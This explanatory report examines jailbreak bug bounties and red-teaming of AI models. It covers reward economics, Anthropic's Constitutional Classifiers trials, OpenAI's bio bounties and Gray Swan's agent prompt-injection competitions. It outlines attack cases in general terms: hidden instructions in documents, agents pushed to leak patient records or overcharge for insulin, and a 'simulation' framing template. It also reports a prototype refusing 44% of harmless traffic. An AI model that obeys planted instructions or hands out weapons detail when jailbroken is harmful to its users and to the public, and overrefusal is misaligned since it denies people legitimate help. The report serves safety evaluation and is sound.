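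Outside these programmes, someone who finds a serious but narrow jailbreak may find no company that will pay for it. Suppose a chemistry teacher discovers that Copilot will explain how to make one particular poison if the request looks like a safety leaflet. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through its research portal but normally pays nothing for them, and it refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. The teacher could apply to join the biology bounty, but a trick that works for one poison would not get a model to answer that bounty's questions, so the report would most likely go unpaid.

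## How do reward rules steer what researchers look for?

Researchers choose their targets partly by what they might earn, so a sponsor's reward rules affect which kinds of flaw they find as well as how many. For example, a chemistry teacher who finds a jailbreak that works for only one poison has little reason to look for another, because no company is likely to pay for either.

### What an entrant can expect to earn

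In a contest that pays only the first person to succeed, an entrant's expected payoff is:

chance of success × chance of being first × reward − cost of effort

"Expected" means the average over many contests of the same kind. The cost of effort includes any fees for using the model and what the entrant could have earned elsewhere in that time.

Suppose a company offers $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. Fifty equally skilled people enter, and there is a 20% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The company will pay out $5,000 on average, so each entrant's average winnings are a fiftieth of that, or $100. An entrant who works 40 hours would therefore earn an average of $2.50 an hour before costs.

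If the entrants succeed or fail independently, each has about a 0.45% chance of finding a jailbreak, and an entrant who finds one has about a 90% chance of being first. Their expected pay is therefore low because the task is so hard, and competition reduces it only slightly.

Other rules would change the sums as follows, again for 40 hours' work and before costs.

| Rule | Each entrant expects | Per hour |
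|---|---|---|
| $25,000 first prize, 50 entrants | $100 | $2.50 |
| Same prize, 10 entrants of the same skill | $109 | $2.73 |
| Same prize, 10 experts who together keep the 20% chance | $500 | $12.50 |
| Same prize, 50 entrants, plus 20 partial awards of $500 | $300 | $7.50 |
| Flat pay of $50 an hour | $2,000 | $50 |

Narrowing the group from fifty people to ten experts lowers the chance that anyone wins from 20% to about 4% if the experts are no better than the rest. To keep the chance at 20%, each expert would have to be about five times as likely to succeed as one of the original fifty. Partial awards triple the expected pay, but only if entrants trust the company to make them. If entrants think the company will make only half of these awards, their expected pay is $200.

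Paying ten testers by the hour would cost the company $20,000 even if they found nothing. The prize costs it $5,000 on average and brings in 2,000 hours of work instead of 400.

In practice, entrants' chances of winning differ. Someone who already has a technique that works on another company's model might have a 10% chance, which is worth $2,500 on average. A single large prize therefore appeals most to people with a head start and to people who overestimate their chances.

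### What each rule encourages

| Rule | What pays best | What researchers may neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per valid flaw | Many small flaws that are quick to prove | Serious flaws that take weeks to find |
| Price scaled to severity | Serious flaws, if the price rises faster than the effort | Flaws whose harm is hard to prove |
| Single prize for the first complete success | One technique that passes the whole test | Narrow flaws and near misses |
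| Partial awards at the sponsor's discretion | Incomplete results with a persuasive write-up | Work the sponsor may not value |
| Shared pool with a leaderboard | Whatever earns the most points per hour | Flaws that score few points |
| Flat pay for time | Thorough testing, including tests that find nothing | Speed |

If a small flaw takes five hours to find and a serious one takes a hundred, a researcher paid a fixed $500 per flaw earns $100 an hour from small flaws and $5 from serious ones. The sponsor would have to pay $10,000 for a serious flaw to match the hourly rate for small ones. Even steeply scaled prices may not be enough. Microsoft pays six times as much for a critical code injection in Copilot as for a moderate one, so a researcher who needs more than six times as long to find a critical one earns more per hour from moderate ones. According to Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty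 schemes have not led to secure software*, some hackers make a living from medium-risk flaws because they are easier to find.

A fixed price also gives researchers a reason to split one weakness into several reports, which is especially easy with jailbreaks.

If only the first person to find a universal jailbreak wins a prize, other researchers have little reason to keep looking once somebody wins, even though the model may have others. Anthropic avoids this by offering its maximum reward for each new universal jailbreak. Competing for a single prize also gives researchers good reason not to share what they have learned.

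When a bounty ranks entries on a leaderboard, its scoring formula influences what researchers look for. In Twitter's 2021 bias bounty, a harm scored higher if it affected more people. Kucenko and colleagues report the Algorithmic Justice League's objection that this discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Twitter did reserve two of its five prizes for the most innovative and the most generalisable entries, which gave researchers some reason to aim for more than a high score. The League also criticised Twitter for giving nothing to the people who first complained about the cropping tool, before the bounty existed.

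### Evidence from software bounties

Researchers on ordinary software bounties seem to go where the rewards are, and rewards get harder to earn as a programme ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne. They modelled a researcher's return as the chance of finding another bug multiplied by the reward for it. The chance falls so quickly that a sponsor can hardly raise rewards enough to make up for it.

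The rate of new reports fell after launch roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since the programme opened. On that curve, a programme that receives 100 reports in its first month will receive about 40 in its tenth. New programmes, where easy bugs remained, drew researchers away from older ones. Maillart and colleagues did not measure how much effort researchers spent searching, so their results cannot show what researchers earned per hour.

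HackerOne gives its hackers nearly the opposite advice. It recommends building a good relationship with a programme, because most programmes raise their rewards as the quality and impact of reports improve. HackerOne's customers benefit when skilled hackers stay, so the company has a commercial interest in giving this advice, but the advice may still be right for someone who knows a product well enough to search it quickly.

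The best evidence on reward amounts comes from Google. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Their data covered 957 vulnerabilities reported by 487 researchers.

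Google received about 37% more vulnerabilities a month after the change, but the statistical tests could not clearly attribute the rise to the higher rewards. The effect on the most valuable reports was easier to see:

| Type of report | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |
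| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |

Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. For exceptional reports it was 1.34, so their number rose by a larger percentage than the pay. For severe flaws it was only 0.24. Because there were so few exceptional reports a month, the true figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.4.

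Google also received reports of three more flaws a month in its most sensitive systems, while flaws in a middle tier became a smaller share of the total. Researchers had apparently moved towards the targets that now paid more. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was much more productive than earlier newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of researcher: professionals, who respond to pay, and "incidental" researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make a report worth writing.

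All six authors were affiliated with Google, and they used its private data. Two other Google programmes that had not changed their rewards had no significant rise over the same period, which makes it more likely that the money was responsible, but the authors could not exclude other causes. They ended the main study in 2024 partly because AI tools changed the market the following year. People used the tools to write large numbers of worthless reports, sometimes more than reviewers could handle. This is consistent with the payoff formula, because even a tiny chance of a reward makes a report worth sending when it takes almost no effort to produce.

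### Which findings apply to AI models?

Researchers probably shift towards better-paid targets in AI bounties too, because the shift depends on how people respond to pay rather than on how software works. But Google's researchers could read the list of rewards before choosing a target, whereas Anthropic keeps its marking rubric private.

Returns may also fall for one version of a model and one set of test questions, since people will try the obvious tricks first. Fixing a software bug removes it, so the supply gradually runs down. But if a developer cannot repair the weakness behind a jailbreak, researchers can keep finding new wordings that exploit it. They may run out of attacks that the company agrees to count as new while still finding ones that work. A new model or classifier can also reopen the search, much as a newly launched bounty programme does in software.

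Google's elasticities are much less likely to apply to biology bounties for AI models. Google's bounty draws on many professionals who already know how to attack websites and can switch between companies' programmes. Few people can both jailbreak a model and judge whether its answers about a pathogen are correct, and raising the prize will not quickly produce more of them. Applications and non-disclosure agreements also make switching between biology bounties slower than switching between open software programmes.

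### Rethink Priorities' designs for AI bounties

Patrick Levermore considered which reward rule to use in an analysis for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and other organisations. He wrote it in the first half of 2023, before most of the current AI programmes existed, and recommended trying three designs.

| Design | How to win | Individual prizes | Expected prize total |
|---|---|---|---|
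| Public bounty run by an independent body | Make a model show a dangerous capability that the organiser has defined | $1,000 to $1 million | $500,000 |
| Public contest run by an AI company | Convince a panel of judges | $100 to $10,000 | $50,000 |
| One-week event for about 20 vetted researchers | Convince a panel of judges, with extra access to the model | Up to $100,000 | $200,000 |

Levermore preferred the independent bounty. Organisers of other AI prizes had told him that precise criteria persuade talented people to spend serious time on a problem, and that vague ones put them off. In the payoff formula, a researcher who can't tell what counts as success has to assume a lower chance of it. But precise criteria are hard to write, and poorly chosen ones would attract talented people to the wrong task.

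Judges can reward findings that nobody thought to list in advance. Levermore cites a 2013 study that recorded 31 awards in Google's Chrome browser bounty for bugs the company considered clever or novel. He also describes a compromise suggested by Adam Gleave, a critic of how companies handle jailbreak reports. A researcher would propose a problem to demonstrate, and the organiser would agree a price before the work began. The researcher would still risk failing, but would not have to guess whether the judges would care about the problem.

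OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 shows how a judged contest can go wrong. It drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits for OpenAI's models, so the average entry earned less than $7. One researcher told Levermore that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and mainly blamed the contest's design. The researcher wanted future entrants to submit several examples of the same problem, which would give them less reason to send in a single odd answer.

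The design for vetted researchers is far more generous. Levermore budgeted $3,000 per participant for travel, lodging and other costs, plus an average of $10,000 in prizes. If participants worked a 40-hour week, the average prize would be $250 an hour, a hundred times the figure in the invented contest. He expected a few large winners to take much of the money, so most participants would get less.

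Levermore still expected AI bounties to do worse than software bounties. Flaws in models are harder to fix, which makes it harder to show researchers and sponsors that reporting a flaw was useful. The harm also often falls on people outside the company, so the company has less financial reason to pay for finding the flaws.

### Do bounties buy cheap labour?

In the invented contest, the company pays an average of $5,000 for 2,000 hours of skilled work, and at least 49 of the 50 entrants get nothing. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly calls this kind of work "speculative labour".

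Kenway, François and colleagues make a similar criticism in the Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 report, *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*. They describe many arrangements for finding vulnerabilities as a form of outsourcing, with pay "ranging from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". They add that bounty platforms tend to favour the organisations that fund them, for instance when deciding whether a researcher may publish a report. Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers for *Bounty Everything* and compare them to gig workers, who lack the job security and access of a company's own security staff.

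Earnings are uneven. By 2022 the top 22 hackers on HackerOne had each earned over $1 million, but fewer than 1% of registered accounts had ever earned a cash reward, according to Rethink Priorities. Many of those accounts probably belong to people who signed up and did little else, so the 1% exaggerates how often serious work goes unpaid. But even skilled bounty hunters rarely make a good living by Western standards, according to research cited by Plantin and Hurel (2025) in *The platformization of cybersecurity*.

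Defenders of bounties reply that people choose whether and when to take part, and that many want something other than money. HackerOne's surveys have repeatedly found that its users care more about learning new skills than about money. Avin and colleagues, several of whom had links to OpenAI, credit software bounties with making systems more secure and increasing trust in the companies that run them. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told Levermore that a bounty should be one layer near the end of a company's security work. A company that follows this advice still has to employ its own testers.

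The reply is convincing for someone who notices a flaw while using Gemini and spends an hour writing it up, but much weaker for a biologist who applies to a private bounty, works on it for weeks and signs an agreement not to show the results to a future employer. A sponsor could answer most of the objection by paying invited researchers for their time and keeping a prize for success. Paying the ten experts in the invented contest $50 an hour, plus the $25,000 prize, would cost the company $25,000 on average.

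## What have bounties on AI models found?

Anthropic has published the most detailed results of any jailbreak bounty. In its first trial, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak in two months. In a public challenge in February 2025, one team found one within a week, and participants in later rounds found more. OpenAI has run four bounties on biological threats, but does not appear to have published how many people took part or whether anyone won.

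### Anthropic's first trial

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that another model generates from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invited people to apply for the first trial by 16 August 2024. The announcement mentioned cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published results cover only these weapons.

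Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. They counted 183 as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. The group included professors, experienced contractors and newcomers.

Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the defences fitted together. A jailbreak that got answers to all ten could earn $15,000, and one that got fewer earned less.

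To mark the answers, Anthropic put the same questions to a model without safeguards and listed the key facts that kept appearing in its replies. Another model then checked how many of those facts each participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the unguarded model's replies. For most of the trial, participants could see which of their answers had passed and try once more.

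Participants submitted 113 reports, and none got passing answers to all ten questions. Nine reports passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant passed on only six even with several reports combined.

The best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours per active participant. The plausible range is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". Sharma and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated, because they relied partly on participants' own reports of their hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. That averages about $20 an hour, eight times the pay in the hypothetical winner-takes-all contest, because Anthropic also paid for partial success.

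The prototype achieved this result by being far too strict for normal use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, though nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks also excludes a report that at first seemed to be one. Anthropic found that an engineering error had let the model produce up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after a classifier had flagged its answer. It blamed the surrounding software and did not count the report. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit flaws in the software as well as in the classifiers, so the count does not measure the security of the whole system that participants attacked.

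The marking also had weaknesses. Long answers could score points through volume alone, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many passing answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a slightly easier set of questions might have produced a winner.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, objected in his post *Constitutional Classifiers* to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step has about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting all the details for a ten-step process. But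 this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source. Someone who gets six steps from Claude might find the other four in a textbook, so Willison's objection is still reasonable.

Even the failed attacks were useful for comparing defences. Sharma and colleagues tried a tenth of the participants' queries on different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding both classifiers cut the rate to 0.5%, so the classifiers provided most of the protection.

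### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a demonstration version with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. More people probably tried, because Anthropic's chart gives 339 as the number of users who passed the first question.

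Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's jailbreak borderline, partly because the entrant had to change it substantially for some questions. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised only two prizes but paid all four winners a total of $55,000.

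Anthropic had already tested an updated version of its classifiers against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but this average could not show whether a determined person would find one technique that worked on every question.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants quickly learned from the marker whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in a live service it could investigate suspicious accounts and block new techniques. But a real attacker could work for months and would not have to stick to one jailbreak.

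The marker refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that marking every submission again would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. It rechecked the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

### What a result of zero shows

Suppose each of the 183 participants in the first trial had the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, and their attempts were independent. The probability that all of them would fail is (1 − *p*)^183. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

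*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/183) ≈ 1.6%

The 95% upper bound on each person's chance is 1.6%, because a higher chance would produce a result of zero less than 5% of the time.

A value of *p* well below that bound could still be dangerous in a product with millions of users. If *p* were 0.4%, there would be about a 48% chance that all 183 participants failed. But if 1,000 similar people attacked the product, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

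The assumption of equal ability is false, since the trial mixed newcomers with people who attack models for a living. If only ten of the 183 had a realistic chance, only their failures would matter, and the upper bound for each of them would rise to 26%. A company could therefore recruit hundreds of beginners, report an impressive number of failures and learn almost nothing about how an expert would do.

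The attempts were not independent either. Participants could all read about the same techniques and all faced the same classifiers, so a technique that failed for one would probably fail for the next. If everyone had tried exactly the same thing, 183 failures would be no more evidence than one, and the upper bound would be 95%.

The 1.6% also applies only to the trial's conditions: about 26 hours' work per participant, a $15,000 reward and ten particular questions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with better incentives.

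The universal jailbreak in February does not contradict the first result, because the questions, the participants and the form of feedback were all different. The classifiers were probably different too. By then Anthropic had built a version with rules on chemical weapons, the subject of the challenge. This version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of Claude.ai's traffic than the model refused without classifiers, which meant letting through many requests that the prototype would have blocked.

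The two results could both have occurred even if nothing had changed. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a success rate of about 0.3%. If each of the 183 people in the first trial had the same chance of success, there was still about a 58% chance that all of them would fail.

### Later rounds and the 2026 classifiers

Anthropic then tested four more systems through bounties, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak "high-risk" if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight, judged by the same half-detail standard as before. In the table below, a universal jailbreak gets passing answers to all eight.

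| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier: one classifier reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage: a cheap classifier sends suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version: a check on the model's internal activity comes first | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

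The classifiers now blocked far less traffic than the prototype, which had blocked 44%. They were precise enough and used little enough compute for everyday use.

The older design was still vulnerable. In its public summary of the research, Anthropic mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, presumably the one from February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list four more against their version of that design, which guarded a later model. The people who found these four estimated that they took an average of 27 hours each, about as long as the average participant spent in the first trial. The universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

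Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest result of the four because the system had the fewest high-risk jailbreaks per query, but the numbers are small. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, the average would be 1.7, so finding only one is no evidence that the production version is harder to break than the two-stage system.

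There is better evidence that reading requests and answers together helps. All three newer systems do this, and they had a combined 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous generation's rate.

Changes in the bounty complicate these comparisons. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on. It raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for narrower ones. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail. Participants may have reported fewer jailbreaks that worked on six questions because they expected less money for them. This would make the newer systems look safer than they were.

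Participants had free access to Anthropic's model, and some may have used it for ordinary work, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They do not give the number of participants, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound per person, as they could for the first trial.

The two-stage system shows most clearly that a bounty can miss a universal jailbreak. No participant found one, but expert testers outside the bounty did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic thanks Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing versions of its classifiers but does not specify who broke this system.

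A successful jailbreak does not necessarily give an attacker the model's full abilities. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74% right normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The added errors would be a problem for an attacker who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy less.

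Anthropic kept participants' attacks for later tests. Cunningham and colleagues compared new classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, excluding those from anyone whose attempts had helped train the classifiers. A bounty can therefore supply test material for years, although testing on old attacks doesn't measure how well a new classifier withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

### Biased crops and wrong documentation

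Two earlier bounties had no list of forbidden questions, and they found very different flaws. In Twitter's 2021 contest, entrants could examine the model that cropped photographs for previews. Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize for showing that the model favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. He altered artificial portraits and measured how the model's output changed. Other prizewinners showed that the model tended to crop out people with white hair and favoured Latin script over Arabic.

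These entrants had to show a pattern of unfair treatment, rather than defeat a safeguard, and persuade judges that it mattered, so the contest had no simple count of successes and failures. They also had the model itself, so they could run the controlled comparisons that Keith could only approximate through a chat window in the Pentagon's bias bounty.

In August 2024 the AI Village, a group that organises events at the DEF CON hacker convention, held a bounty on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI*, the organisers' account, reports that 495 people took part. They won cash by showing that what the institute had published about the model's purpose, abilities and hazards was wrong or incomplete. A panel from the institute judged the reports and decided what to change.

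This rule avoids much of the argument over what counts as intended behaviour, because a report only has to show a gap between the documentation and the model. The institute could also act on a valid report immediately by correcting the documentation, even if nobody knew how to fix the model.

### Results that companies have not published

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) describes a ten-question test of ChatGPT Agent, like the one the company later used for GPT-5. The GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part, how many hours they spent or any awards for these bounties or the one on GPT-5.6.

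OpenAI doubled the main prize in its GPT-5.5 bounty with 18 days of testing left. Only the first winner could claim that prize, so the increase weakly suggests that nobody had won it yet. However, OpenAI may also have changed the rule then to pay for more than one jailbreak.

OpenAI promises in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) to reproduce reported jailbreaks, add protections and test again. The card also describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. Neither statement shows whether anyone in a bounty has succeeded, and participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty cannot say because they signed non-disclosure agreements.

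Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the permanent programme it opened in March 2026. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its 2024 bias bounty either. Google and Microsoft pay for reports of flaws that allow data theft or agent hijacking rather than reports of harmful answers, so their results would be weak evidence of how well a model resists jailbreaks.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate an overall success rate for jailbreak bounties or to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's silence could mean that nobody won or that it prefers not to publicise a successful jailbreak. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which wrote the questions, marked the answers and had a commercial interest in the outcome. In its favour, Anthropic published the successful attacks as well as the failures.

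Companies could publish much more about their bounties without helping attackers. They could report the number of active participants, the hours they spent and queries they made, how many questions the best jailbreak got the model to answer, the total paid and the share of harmless requests refused. These figures would not reveal how any jailbreak worked, and Anthropic published nearly all of them for its first trial.

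## How does a bug bounty differ from red-teaming?

A sponsor pays a red team for testing and a bounty hunter for finding something. A red team can therefore report the attacks that failed, while a bounty usually records only the ones that worked. People often mix up the two names. HackerOne, for example, called Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 an "AI red teaming challenge", though it paid bounties.

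In their usual forms, the two compare as follows.

| | Red team | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | A few staff, contractors or invited experts | Anyone who meets the entry rules |
| How does the sponsor choose them? | By skill, before the work starts | It often doesn't, though private bounties vet applicants |
| What does it pay for? | Time | Accepted findings |
| What can testers see? | Often unreleased versions, system instructions and logs | Usually only what customers see |
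| When do they work? | Mostly before release, for an agreed period | Mostly after release, often with no end date |
| Who decides what they cover? | The sponsor and the team agree a plan | The sponsor sets the scope, and researchers choose targets within it |
| What does silence mean? | The planned attacks failed | The attacks failed, or nobody tried them |

Several of these differences come from vetting. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that bounty hunters, unlike red teams, are not vetted in advance. A company is unlikely to give strangers an unreleased model or its internal logs, so participants in an open bounty normally have to wait for the release and test only the public product.

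A red team's plan can be vague too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions for a team to settle, such as which system it is testing, what kind of attacker it assumes, what counts as success and how many of its members come from outside. A bounty's organisers can settle most of these questions in the rules, but they can't determine how many hours anyone spends on each part of the product.

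### One assistant, tested twice

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that summarises leases and inspection reports for property managers and can open files in a customer's shared folders. The assistant has four faults that the company doesn't know about. Hidden text in a document can make it leave out a clause. It sometimes opens files that the user has no permission to read. It is much easier to trick in Portuguese than in English. And in about one lease in 200, it leaves out an important exception with no attacker involved.

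The company first hires a red team of four people for three weeks to test hidden text. They try 20 methods of hiding an instruction, each in 30 leases. Two of the methods work, and the other 18 fail every time. The failures are useful because the team has recorded them. If an instruction in a footnote fails in all 30 leases, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 9.5%, by the formula used for Anthropic's first trial (1 − 0.05^(1/30)). After the company repairs the assistant, the team can repeat the same 600 attempts to see what has changed.

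But the team tests only in English and only for hidden text, so it misses the Portuguese problem and the permissions fault. About three of its 600 summaries also leave out an exception they should include. A tester checking whether a planted instruction worked could easily overlook these omissions.

The company then opens a bounty and receives nine valid reports in six months. Seven describe versions of the same hidden-text trick. The other two describe faults that the red team missed. A researcher in Lisbon found one because he or she happened to use a Portuguese lease, and the other came from someone who always checks file permissions because websites often get them wrong.

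A lack of reports about footnotes could mean that fifty people tried attacks using them and failed, or that nobody thought of it. Researchers have little reason to write up a failed attack, since it earns nothing and can lower their HackerOne score. The company's logs contain the failed attempts, but they look much like ordinary customers uploading odd documents. Separate test accounts would help distinguish them. Anthropic gave participants their own access, so it could estimate how hard people had tried to break its classifiers.

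The bounty probably won't uncover the dropped exceptions either. A property manager might notice one, but it would look like a single mistake, and many programmes reject reports of false output.

### Invited bounties, competitions and unpaid exercises

Anthropic's bounties on unreleased safeguards combined features of bug bounties and red-teaming. The company chose the participants and recorded their failures, as it might with a red team, but paid for results, as in a bug bounty.

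Public attack competitions admit far more people. Gray Swan, a security company founded by two Carnegie Mellon professors, runs them on a website called the Arena. Its largest published competition, held with Britain's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, tested 22 models, some unreleased, acting as agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, entrants had to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records, and in another, make a sales agent charge at least $350 for a vial of insulin legally capped at $35. They could attack by chatting with the agent or by planting instructions in material it would read.

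The organisers hid the models' names and added new scenarios each week. An AI system judged each submission first, and entrants could appeal to human experts. Entrants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successful attacks, speed, and being first to break a model.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Although 3.4% of attempts succeeded, the paper's average success rate is 12.7% because it is measured per user session, and each session presumably contained several attempts. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct chat in 5.7%. The prize pool works out at about $86 per entrant and less than $3 per successful attack, so this was a very cheap way to collect attacks, largely because entrants did the work for little pay.

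Gray Swan held a three-week follow-up contest on planted instructions, with a $40,000 prize pool. This time, an attack usually had to make the agent do harm and leave no sign of the attack in the agent's reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

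The organisers logged failed attempts, so their results are informative even for scenarios where nobody succeeded. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each of the other 24 scenarios would have had about 320 failed attempts, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.9%. They did not spread them evenly, so the bound is higher for scenarios with fewer attempts and lower for those with more. Even this rough estimate would be impossible for a bounty that received only the successful attacks.

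The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the follow-up, whereas reports to a software bounty usually tail off. But Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies, so a reworded attack counted again, and the steady rise does not show that entrants kept finding new weaknesses. In a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, 63 came from one person and used nearly the same template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation. Together, those 63 attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Under ordinary bounty rules, that person might have earned a single reward for all of them.

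The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. A real attacker would often have to guess both. The success rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often real attackers will succeed.

Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received all the attacks. CAISI explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it wants such data because real attackers, unlike fixed tests, keep adapting. In an ordinary bounty, only the sponsor receives the reports, and it need not share them with regulators or customers.

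Gray Swan now runs the competition several times a year. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection and other companies have also sponsored a three-week public bounty on agents in the form customers use. This brings the competition format closer to a normal bounty.

Some crowdsourced exercises pay nothing. The Pentagon's military medicine pilot apparently worked this way, using the department's own health staff as testers. The contest site Huntr offered only "bragging rights" in a challenge to make a support chatbot reveal its hidden tools. Organisers who don't pay avoid arguments over who deserves a reward, but they depend on people who find the task interesting or whose employers give them time for it.

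### Automated testers

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the three typical parts of an automated red team: a model that writes attacks, the target, and a model that judges the results. For the property managers' assistant, the attacking model would hide an instruction in a lease. If the judging model found the clause still in the summary, the attacking model would try another wording, and it could repeat this thousands of times overnight. Older models often make better attackers because their weaker safeguards let them write harmful material.

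This makes repetition much cheaper, because a company could rerun the red team's 600 attempts on every new version of the assistant without hiring anyone. Checking the results still takes a lot of work, though. If the judging model wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, 100,000 failed attacks will produce 1,000 false alarms for people to sort through.

Gray Swan trains Shade, its automated attacker, on attacks from its Arena competitions, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. One entrant, a security engineer at a games company, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year, or less than $10 each, while Gray Swan can keep reusing the data.

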